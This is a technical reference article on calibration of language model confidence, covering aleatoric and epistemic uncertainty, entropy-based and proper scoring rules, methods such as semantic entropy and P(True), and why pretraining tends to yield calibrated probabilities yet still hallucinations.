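# Calibration of language model confidence, and the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

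## Calibration and the two sources of uncertainty

A language model predicts text and assigns a probability to everything it writes. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. People who rely on a well-calibrated model can use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

Low confidence can have two causes. One is aleatoric uncertainty, where the right answer itself varies, as the result of a coin toss does. The other is epistemic uncertainty, where the answer is definite, like the birth year of a minor poet, but the model lacks the knowledge to give it. A model can produce the same probability in either case.

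### How a language model assigns probabilities

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the university lecture *Pretraining Large Language Models*, Zhong describes the core mechanism as taking in text and outputting a probability distribution over the next token. To write an answer, a program picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

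Since every step has a probability, a whole answer has one too. It is the product of the steps:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{t} P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{question and earlier tokens})$$

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model assigns probability 0.8 to "Can" as the first token and 0.99 to "berra" after "Can". The string "Canberra" then has probability 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. "The capital is Canberra" gives the same answer but is a different string with its own probability, so the model's probability for the answer Canberra is spread over many wordings.

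The probabilities come out of training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, step by step to improve a score. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Its data is a huge body of text, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes out its score as a sum of logarithms:

$$\sum_{t} \log P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

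The score rises when the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. This stage produces a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any particular task. It may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on a small, carefully chosen set of instructions with good responses. *Controllable AI* describes this step as adding little raw capability and mostly shaping how the model responds.

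Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model writes its own answers, and the algorithm makes answers with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains that the reward can come from a second neural network that has learned people's preferences between pairs of answers, or from fixed rules that compare an answer with a reference. The simplest rule, the correctness-only reward, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Pretraining scores the model's probabilities directly, but this reward depends only on the answer, so a lucky guess earns as much as a correct answer the model was confident in.

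### Calibration

Weather forecasting supplies the standard example. Every evening a forecaster announces a probability of rain for the next day. To check her calibration, collect all the days for which she announced 70% and count how many were wet. If rain fell on about 70 in every 100 of them, and if the same agreement holds for her 10% days, her 20% days and every other number she uses, she is well calibrated. In symbols,

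$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{forecast} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

If rain fell on only 50 of every 100 days with a 70% forecast, she was overconfident about rain.

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and checking it takes many of them. A single day provides almost no evidence. If it rains after a forecast of 10%, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because it should rain after one in ten such forecasts.

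Calibration is also only part of forecasting well. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Another forecaster might predict 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one. Her forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, but she is badly calibrated because it always rains when she predicts 60% and never when she predicts 40%.

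For a language model, the event being forecast is that its answer is right. Confidence here means an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability of that event, which either the model gives or someone computes from the model. Obtaining and scoring these estimates requires specific methods.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads. The usual way in is through surprise. An outcome with probability $p$ carries a surprise of $-\log_2 p$ bits: 0 bits if it was certain, 1 bit if it had probability 1/2, 2 bits if it had probability 1/4. The entropy of a distribution is its average surprise:

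$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits.

Cross-entropy is the average surprise of someone whose forecast may be wrong. The outcomes follow the true distribution $p$, while the surprise depends on the forecast $q$:

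$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 q(x)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the part of that surprise which a better forecast would have avoided:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = H(p,q) - H(p)$$

It is zero when the forecast equals the true distribution and positive otherwise. With coins, the numbers come out as follows.

| True chance of heads | Forecast of heads | Entropy (bits) | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
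|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.00 | 1.74 | 0.74 |

KL divergence is not symmetric. It is larger for a forecast of 90% heads on a fair coin than for a forecast of 50% on a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, because the confident forecast has a large logarithmic loss on the half of the tosses that land tails.

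Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, which is the sum of logarithms above with its sign reversed and averaged over tokens, up to the choice of unit. Training on KL divergence would be equivalent. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Predictions to Decisions* that the two differ only by a term that does not depend on the forecaster, so they rank any set of forecasters identically. But a sample of outcomes is enough to estimate cross-entropy, whereas KL divergence also requires the best available distribution, which nobody has for ordinary text.

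A forecast of 50% has a log loss of 1 bit per toss on both the fair coin and the 90% coin. No forecast could do better on the fair coin, but more than half of the loss on the 90% coin is avoidable. Someone who sees only the average loss cannot tell the two cases apart.

Entropy can also describe a forecaster's own beliefs. Suppose her penalty is $-\log_2$ of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025), following the statistician Philip Dawid, shows that she minimizes the penalty she expects by reporting exactly what she believes, and that this expected penalty is the entropy of her beliefs. If she instead guesses a single value and the penalty is the squared error, the smallest penalty she can expect is the variance of her beliefs. Neither the entropy nor the variance guarantees that her beliefs are accurate.

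### Two coins with the same forecast

A forecaster must give the probability of heads on the next toss of each of two coins. She knows that one coin is fair and that the other has either two heads or two tails. She has no reason to think two heads more likely than two tails. Her forecast is therefore 50% for both coins, and each forecast has an entropy of 1 bit.

Her uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric because the outcome varies from toss to toss and she knows everything about how it varies. She is also uncertain about the one-sided coin, but that uncertainty is epistemic because nothing about the coin varies and she is only missing a fact.

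Suppose she then watches one toss of each coin, and both land heads. Her forecast of heads stays at 50% for the fair coin but rises to 100% for the one-sided coin, and the entropy of that second forecast drops from 1 bit to 0.

She could have expressed the difference before any toss by forecasting several tosses together. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024 with the fair coin and 1 in 2 with the one-sided coin. Wen and colleagues give a similar example with unequal probabilities. One agent is sure that a coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads on each toss. Another believes that the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. Both give tails on the next toss a probability of 1/3, so scoring their forecasts of single tosses cannot distinguish them. But the first agent gives $n$ tails in a row a probability of $(1/3)^n$,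 while the second still gives 1/3.

A calibration check on single tosses fails in the same way. Suppose the forecaster is given a thousand coins, half with two heads and half with two tails, and predicts a 50% chance of heads for the first toss of each. Half land heads, so she is perfectly calibrated, even though she could have learned which kind each coin was by looking at it.

Most cases lie between these extremes. An observer who starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and then sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, should forecast heads with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. One head in two tosses gives 50%, and so do twenty heads in forty, but one further head moves the first forecast to 60% and the second only to about 51%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models' estimates reflect this difference. They gave nine open-weight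 models the evidence of earlier tosses, appended new ones, and used the shift in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. For an ideal observer, 64 old tosses are worth 64 new ones. For the models, they were worth between 20 and 53 when written out toss by toss, and between 9 and 151 when summarized as counts, depending on the model. The largest models did no better than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the text, the figure was between 58 and 67. So, at least on this very simple task, a language model's forecast can be sensible even when its response to further evidence is badly off.

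Ordinary questions can also involve either kind of uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer a 50% probability in both cases. A dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word, but no book would help predict the toss. Similarly, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no extra context or training data would let a language model predict a fair coin better than 50%. Language also varies in a way that coin tosses don't, because many requests ("name a city in France") have several right answers. A model that spreads its probability over those answers does not necessarily lack knowledge.

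### Where the terms come from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, according to TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*. The philosopher Ian Hacking made the pair prominent in his history *The Emergence of Probability* (1975). He called probability "Janus-faced", after the two-faced Roman god, because the word means both the frequency of an event and a degree of belief. In *Duality* (2006), a chapter in the book's second edition, Hacking dates the birth of probability to the decade around 1660. Both meanings were present almost from the start. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, find the aleatoric meaning in Pascal and Fermat's work on how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game, and the epistemic meaning in Pascal's wager on the existence of God, who either exists or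 does not.

People still conflate the two sources of uncertainty. In *The History of Emergences*, an essay on Hacking's book, Daston (2007) lists possible meanings of the sentence "there is a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow." It could describe how sure the meteorologists are, or it could mean that rain fell on 70% of similar days in the past, which is closest to the official interpretation. Calibration connects these two readings because it requires a number stated as a degree of belief to match the observed frequency.

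Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* recounts an older example, from the mathematician Laplace, that is close to the one-sided coin. Someone receives a coin and knows that it is biased, but not which way. The probability of heads is 1/2 if it means a degree of belief, but if it means a property of the coin, all we know is that it is not 1/2.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeler sees none. The label therefore depends on who the modeler is and what data and models they have. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a die roll, which is pure chance to an ordinary observer but would be predictable to someone who had measured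 the die's starting position and every rotation. Researchers still dispute whether reducibility is the right test.

A few machine learning researchers used the terms *aleatoric* and *epistemic* in the early 2010s. According to Bickford Smith and colleagues, the terms became more popular after work from 2016 and 2017, including *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017). Kendall and Gal built image-recognition networks that estimated the two kinds of uncertainty separately for each pixel. The aleatoric estimate rose along the edges of objects and for things far from the camera, where the image itself is ambiguous. The epistemic estimate rose on pixels that were hard for the model, and it was high in one street scene where the network failed to pick out a footpath. Kendall and Gal argued that enough data can remove epistemic uncertainty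 but not aleatoric uncertainty.

### What more study can change

A forecaster who has to decide immediately may not care which kind of uncertainty she has. If she wins a dollar for guessing the next toss correctly, the bet is worth 50 cents on either coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often use this argument to defend working with a single probability. They reply that the forecaster can often delay the decision, decline to make it, or gather more information first.

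Suppose she can pay to watch one toss before she bets. Watching is worth nothing if the coin is fair, but if it is one-sided, watching makes her certain of winning the dollar, so she should pay up to 50 cents for it.

Labeled examples cost money, so anyone who trains a model faces the same choice on a larger scale. Gruber and colleagues report an experiment in which labeling cases with high epistemic uncertainty improved a model more than labeling random cases or those whose predictions had the highest entropy. Adding cases with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. Likewise, the forecast for both coins is 50%, but more study can improve only the forecast for the one-sided coin.

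## Reading a confidence from a language model and scoring it

A language model's confidence in an answer can come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from a comparison of repeated answers, from the network's internal values, or from the text the model writes. These sources often give different confidences for the same answer. Some are unavailable for many commercial models, which return only text, as Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*.

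| Method | Source of the number | Access needed | Answers generated per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Sample agreement | Share of repeated answers that match | Text | Often 5 to 20 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of repeated answers over meanings | Text and a second, smaller model | About 10 |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when a prompt asks if the answer is right | Token probabilities | 1, plus a short check |
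| Activation classifier | The network's internal values | The network itself and a set of graded answers | 1 |
| Stated confidence | A number in the model's text | Text | 1 |

### Token probabilities

The simplest measure of a model's confidence in an answer is the product of the answer's token probabilities. This works well when the answer has only one form, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, but in free text the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The most probable string has a probability of only 0.5, although the two strings that mean Paris have a total probability of 0.9.

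The product also shrinks as an answer gets longer. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.35, so a long answer looks doubtful even if the model was fairly certain of every token. A common fix is to use the geometric mean, $P^{1/n}$ for an answer of $n$ tokens, which is 0.9 in this example. Kuhn and colleagues note that this has little theoretical justification, since it assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. It can also hide an error. If a 20-token sentence contains one name with probability 0.2 and every other token is certain, the geometric mean is still 0.92.

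Some tokens matter more than others when measuring a model's confidence. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) describes a model completing a price that begins "$1,". The price is uncertain if "699" and "499" both have high probability, but if "an" and "the" both do a few words later, only the wording is uncertain. The method uses the words that surround candidate tokens in Wikipedia to estimate which tokens contradict each other. Two prices can replace each other in a text, so they have similar neighbors, whereas "an" and "the" do not.

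Reasoning models add another problem because they write out their working before the answer. The working usually contains the final answer already, so the answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1 even if the working is wrong. These probabilities are conditional on one chain of reasoning, and a second attempt might have reached a different answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, observed these inflated probabilities in a model they had trained to answer questions requiring facts from several paragraphs.

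### Repeated samples

Running the model several times captures that variation. The confidence in an answer is the share of samples that match it. For example, if 14 of 20 samples answer "Canberra", the confidence is 0.7. This estimate is rough. Its standard error is about 0.1 in this example, and with five samples the confidence can only be a multiple of 0.2.

A program can easily match numbers or option letters, but it has to compare sentences by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for this purpose. They sample a set of answers, then compare them in pairs using a smaller model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Two answers belong to the same semantic class if each implies the other. The comparison includes the question, because the answer "Paris" implies nothing without it. In a check against 300 hand-labeled cases, this test was right 92.7% of the time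 on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

The last step adds up the probabilities within each class and takes the entropy of the totals:

$$P(c) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s), \qquad \text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c P(c) \log_2 P(c)$$

In the Paris example, the three strings have an entropy of 1.36 bits. Merging the two that mean Paris leaves two classes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits.

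Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They also showed that the method works without token probabilities, using the share of samples in each class to estimate the class's probability. For biographies and other long passages, they split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed the semantic entropy of fresh answers to those questions.

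Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about a question, not its confidence in one answer. In the Paris example it is 0.47 bits whether the model outputs "Paris" or "London", though "Paris" deserves far more confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence in this way and notes that the literature often blurs the two. The probability of the answer's own class, 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "London", is a confidence in the sense used throughout this reference.

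All sampling methods miss errors that a model makes every time. If the training text contains a common misconception, all twenty samples may repeat it, and the semantic entropy is then zero. Grouping the samples by meaning can also fail. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about the launch of a television service to which some samples answered "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The algorithm put these in separate classes and so flagged an answer that was probably fine.

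The wording of the question also affects the samples. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated paraphrases of trivia questions, such as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" Six samples, one from each of six paraphrases, separated right from wrong answers better than six samples from the original wording. Samples from a single wording can therefore agree partly because of that wording.

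### Asking the model about its answer

Another approach is to prompt the model with its own answer and a question about whether that answer is true. The confidence, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token "True". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* traces the idea to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. Because the judgment is a single token, its probability is not split among paraphrases. But the method depends on the model's ability to check its own answer, and a model without the knowledge to answer a question may also lack the knowledge needed to detect that its answer is wrong.

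The model can also state its confidence as a number. To get this stated confidence, a prompt asks for an answer and the probability that it is right, often on a scale from 0 to 100. This requires no special access and uses only a few extra tokens. But the number is text that the model learned to produce, and Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge. It also changes with the wording of the prompt, according to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), although most benchmarks use a single prompt. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports overconfidence in models' verbal expressions of certainty.

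Several variants try to make the number more meaningful by including competing answers. One prompt asks for a list of candidates with confidences that add up to 1, including an entry for "none of the above". Another method asks about each candidate separately and then corrects for contradictions. If a model gives Paris 0.9 and London 0.8 as the capital of France, they cannot both be right, and dividing by the total of 1.7 lowers the confidence in Paris to about 0.53. Other methods score hedging words such as "probably" instead of asking for a number, using either a fixed table or a second model that reads the words in context.

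### Internal activations

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. Researchers can record the activations for many answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the mark from the activations. The classifier's output is a confidence that the answer is right. This method is appealing because activations can carry information about whether an answer is true that the text does not express.

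The weakness of such a classifier is that it may fail on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. Farquhar and colleagues found that theirs did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions. Damani and colleagues trained a classifier on the last layer of their model, and its calibration error was 0.10 on the kind of questions it was trained on but 0.38 on other datasets.

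Semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes classifiers that reduce this computation by predicting the semantic entropy from the activations. It also describes training a model to write the classifier's number as its stated confidence, after which the classifier is no longer needed.

### Four scores

Suppose a model has answered $N$ questions. Let $q_i$ be its confidence in answer $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the two, and the log score is the average surprise:

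$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i - a_i)^2$$

$$\text{Log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[a_i \log_2 q_i + (1-a_i)\log_2(1-q_i)\right]$$

Lower is better for both. They are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for confidence $q$ is

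$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. For the log score, the avoidable part is the KL divergence, which is also zero only at $q = p$. The two differ most in how they treat extreme mistakes. A wrong answer with confidence 1 adds 1 to the sum in the Brier score but makes the log score infinite.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin $B_m$ a weight proportional to its number of answers:

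$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

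### A worked example

Consider 100 answers in two groups.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. For the Brier score, a right answer with confidence 0.9 contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. With confidence 0.6, the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36. The mean is

$$\frac{45(0.01) + 15(0.81) + 24(0.16) + 16(0.36)}{100} = 0.222.$$

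This number mixes calibration and discrimination, but the algebra above can separate them. Let group $k$ have confidence $q_k$, accuracy $r_k$ and a share $w_k$ of all answers, and let $\bar r$ be the overall accuracy, here 0.69. Within a group, the mean squared error is $(q_k - r_k)^2 + r_k(1-r_k)$. Averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (q_k - r_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (r_k - \bar r)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar r(1-\bar r)}_{\text{base-rate variance}}$$

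Miscalibration is 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy, so it is higher when a model sorts its answers into more and less accurate groups. Here resolution is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054. Base-rate variance depends only on how many answers are right, and is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139. The total is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.222.

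We can compare a system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.69 with a repaired version of the original that changes each 0.9 to 0.75.

| System | ECE | Brier score | Log score (bits) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.2220 | 0.955 | 0.584 |
| Always 0.69 | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.893 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 changed to 0.75 | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.875 | 0.584 |

The constant system beats the original on three of the four scores, but it cannot help anyone decide which answers to check. Its ECE is perfect because its confidence always equals its average accuracy, like a forecaster who predicts the average chance of rain every day. The original loses more from overconfidence than it gains from sorting its answers, and the repair removes the overconfidence while keeping the sorting. The repair does not change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences. Dividing them all by ten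 would not change it either.

Recalibrating a model requires a set of graded answers, which might show, for example, that answers given 0.9 confidence are right 75% of the time. This is much easier than improving discrimination, which requires new information about individual answers. Neither ECE nor AUROC is sufficient alone, because a system can score perfectly on ECE without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, or score well on AUROC with confidences far from its actual accuracy.

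Papers do not always distinguish calibration from discrimination. Cox and colleagues describe their gain from paraphrasing as better calibration, but they measured it with AUROC, which reflects how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

### How bins change the ECE

In the example, each bin contains a single confidence value, so binning causes no problems. Real confidences vary, so the ECE depends on where the bin boundaries are.

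Merging bins into wider ones can never raise the ECE, but it can lower it by letting overconfidence in one group of answers cancel underconfidence in another. If 32 of the 40 answers with confidence 0.6 had been right instead of 24, the ECE with a bin for each group would be 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17. With one bin for everything, the average confidence would be 0.78 and the accuracy 0.77, so the ECE would be only 0.01.

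Very narrow bins cause the opposite error, making a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a model gives 100 answers with confidences very close to 0.7 and 70 are right, the ECE is about 0 when all the answers share one bin. When each answer has its own bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.3 for every right answer and 0.7 for every wrong one, so the ECE rises to about 0.42.

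Ten bins is a common choice, used by Damani and colleagues and by Wang and Zhang. But when most confidences are above 0.9, most answers fall in one bin. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) therefore also calculated an adaptive ECE, which sets the bin boundaries according to where the confidences lie. The Brier score and the log score need no bins, which is a good reason to report at least one of them.

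All four scores also depend on how answers are graded. Damani and colleagues required an exact match with a reference for some of their questions, while Wang and Zhang had another language model grade free-text answers. Liu and colleagues warn that the choice of grading method can strongly affect the conclusions, and the choice is even harder when a question has several valid answers.

### How the methods compare

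In the 2024 experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy clearly outperformed three other methods. Its AUROC across 30 combinations of models and tasks was 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy that counts differently worded strings as different answers, and 0.687 for a classifier on activations. Those models are now old, and P(True) was already improving with model size.

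No single method performs best across newer comparisons. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on models that answered without writing out any reasoning. In the overall ranking on small models, two measures of agreement among samples came first, the probability of the whole answer second, and methods that ask the model about its answer third. Both agreement measures score how similar the samples are in meaning instead of sorting them into strict classes. The overall ranking does not reflect large differences between models, such as those between two models of similar size on trivia questions.

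| Method | Qwen3-4B: AUROC | Qwen3-4B: ECE | Llama-3.2-3B: AUROC | Llama-3.2-3B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.847 | 0.217 | 0.597 | 0.518 |
| Sample agreement | 0.757 | 0.378 | 0.836 | 0.190 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.753 | 0.512 | 0.814 | 0.306 |
| P(True) | 0.858 | 0.535 | 0.487 | 0.210 |
| Stated confidence | 0.731 | 0.201 | 0.518 | 0.436 |

On the first model, P(True) had the best AUROC of the five methods but the worst ECE, while stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst AUROC. The choice between them therefore depends on which score is used. On the second model, P(True) discriminated no better than chance. Sampling was the safer choice across these two models, though it was not the best on both.

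The ECEs of sampling methods should be read with some caution. An entropy is not a probability, so researchers have to convert it to a number between 0 and 1 before calculating an ECE. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions per dataset for such adjustments. A different conversion that ranks the answers in the same order would change the ECE but not the AUROC.

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that use only text, on four models, and no method was best in every case. Methods that compare candidate answers generally did well, as did combinations of different signals, such as one that gives a weight of 0.7 to agreement among samples and 0.3 to the model's verdict on its own answer. For stated confidence on open-ended questions, the study tested four kinds of prompt. With one pass, the prompts' average AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.77 and their average ECE from 0.14 to 0.25. Averaging the stated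 numbers over five samples raised the AUROC to 0.79–0.83 and lowered the ECE to 0.09–0.15, with almost no change in accuracy. The prompt that made candidates' confidences add up to 1 had the best averages in both settings. But averaging over samples could make the ECE several times worse when a model was already right about 95% of the time and stated suitably high confidences.

Results for hedging words conflict. Tao and colleagues evaluated 80 models on a hard multiple-choice test and found that hedging gave better calibration and discrimination than token probabilities or stated numbers. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, hedging had the worst average AUROC and ECE of the four kinds of prompt. The results probably differ because Tao and colleagues had a second language model read the hedges in context, whereas Wang and Zhang converted fixed phrases to fixed numbers. Part of the advantage Tao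 and colleagues found for small models was artificial, because these models often failed to follow the instructions and the second model scored those answers, many of which were wrong, as uncertain.

No method did well in a large test on long chains of reasoning. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) uses 347,496 answers, with their reasoning, from six open-weight models. The researchers trained classifiers on ten datasets and tested them on six others, covering medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.603 and an ECE of 0.279. The best classifiers on activations reached an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.66 and an ECE of 0.15 to 0.18, and more elaborate designs did not reliably help. A classifier given the reasoning as text had the highest AUROC, but only 0.672. Tuning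 for AUROC alone often made calibration very poor, so the researchers tuned for a weighted mix of AUROC and ECE. They left out repeated sampling because generating several long chains of reasoning for every question would have taken too much computation.

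## Why pretraining produces calibrated probabilities

A model that perfectly minimized cross-entropy in pretraining would give the true probabilities and so be calibrated. No real model comes close to the true distribution of text, but imperfect models can still be calibrated because miscalibration is one of the easiest errors for training to remove.

### Miscalibration as avoidable loss

Suppose a model's favored answer is right only 60% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 0.7. The average log loss on whether the answer is right is then 0.6 × 0.515 + 0.4 × 1.737 = 1.004 bits. Lowering every 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.971 bits without any new knowledge about the questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses these percentages to argue that a well-trained model should already have made such an easy improvement.

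*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version, as does its published version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Let $p$ be the distribution of real text and $\hat p$ the model's distribution. For a given threshold, let $T$ be the set of texts whose probability under the model is above it. Then $p(T)$ is the share of real text that falls in $T$, and $\hat p(T)$ is the share of the model's output that does.

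Now multiply the model's probability for every text in $T$ by a factor $s$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. With natural logarithms, the loss becomes

$$L(s) = L(1) - p(T)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 - \hat p(T) + s\,\hat p(T)\bigr),$$

and its slope at $s = 1$, where the model is unchanged, is

$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(T) - p(T).$$

If 60% of the model's output but only 50% of real text lies in $T$, the slope is 0.1, so a slightly smaller $s$ would lower the loss. At a local minimum the slope is zero, so the two shares are equal. Kalai and colleagues measure miscalibration by the size of the gap between the shares, which they call $\delta$. The shares match at a local minimum even if the model is far from $p$ in other ways, as long as it is flexible enough to make this one adjustment.

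A small $\delta$ is a weak requirement because it concerns a single threshold, and even a model that gives every possible text the same probability satisfies it. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its probabilities would reduce its loss by much.

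This argument is about the loss on new text. A model that has memorized its training examples can have a very low loss on them and still be overconfident on other examples. Nakkiran and colleagues think this explains why image classifiers are sometimes severely overconfident. Developers of classifiers often keep training for accuracy after the loss on test data has started to rise, whereas developers of language models monitor that loss and stop before it rises.

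### Why a calibrated model still makes errors

When a base model completes a sentence about the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training data, the best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Each date is right one time in 365, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but almost every birthday it writes is false. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations.

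Kalai and colleagues generalize the example by comparing two tasks, generating valid text and recognizing it. They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. The recognition test consists half of real text and half of errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as "valid" when the model's probability for it is above $1/|E|$. Let $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ be the share of the test it gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ the share of errors in the text it generates. Then

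$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the gap at the threshold $1/|E|$.

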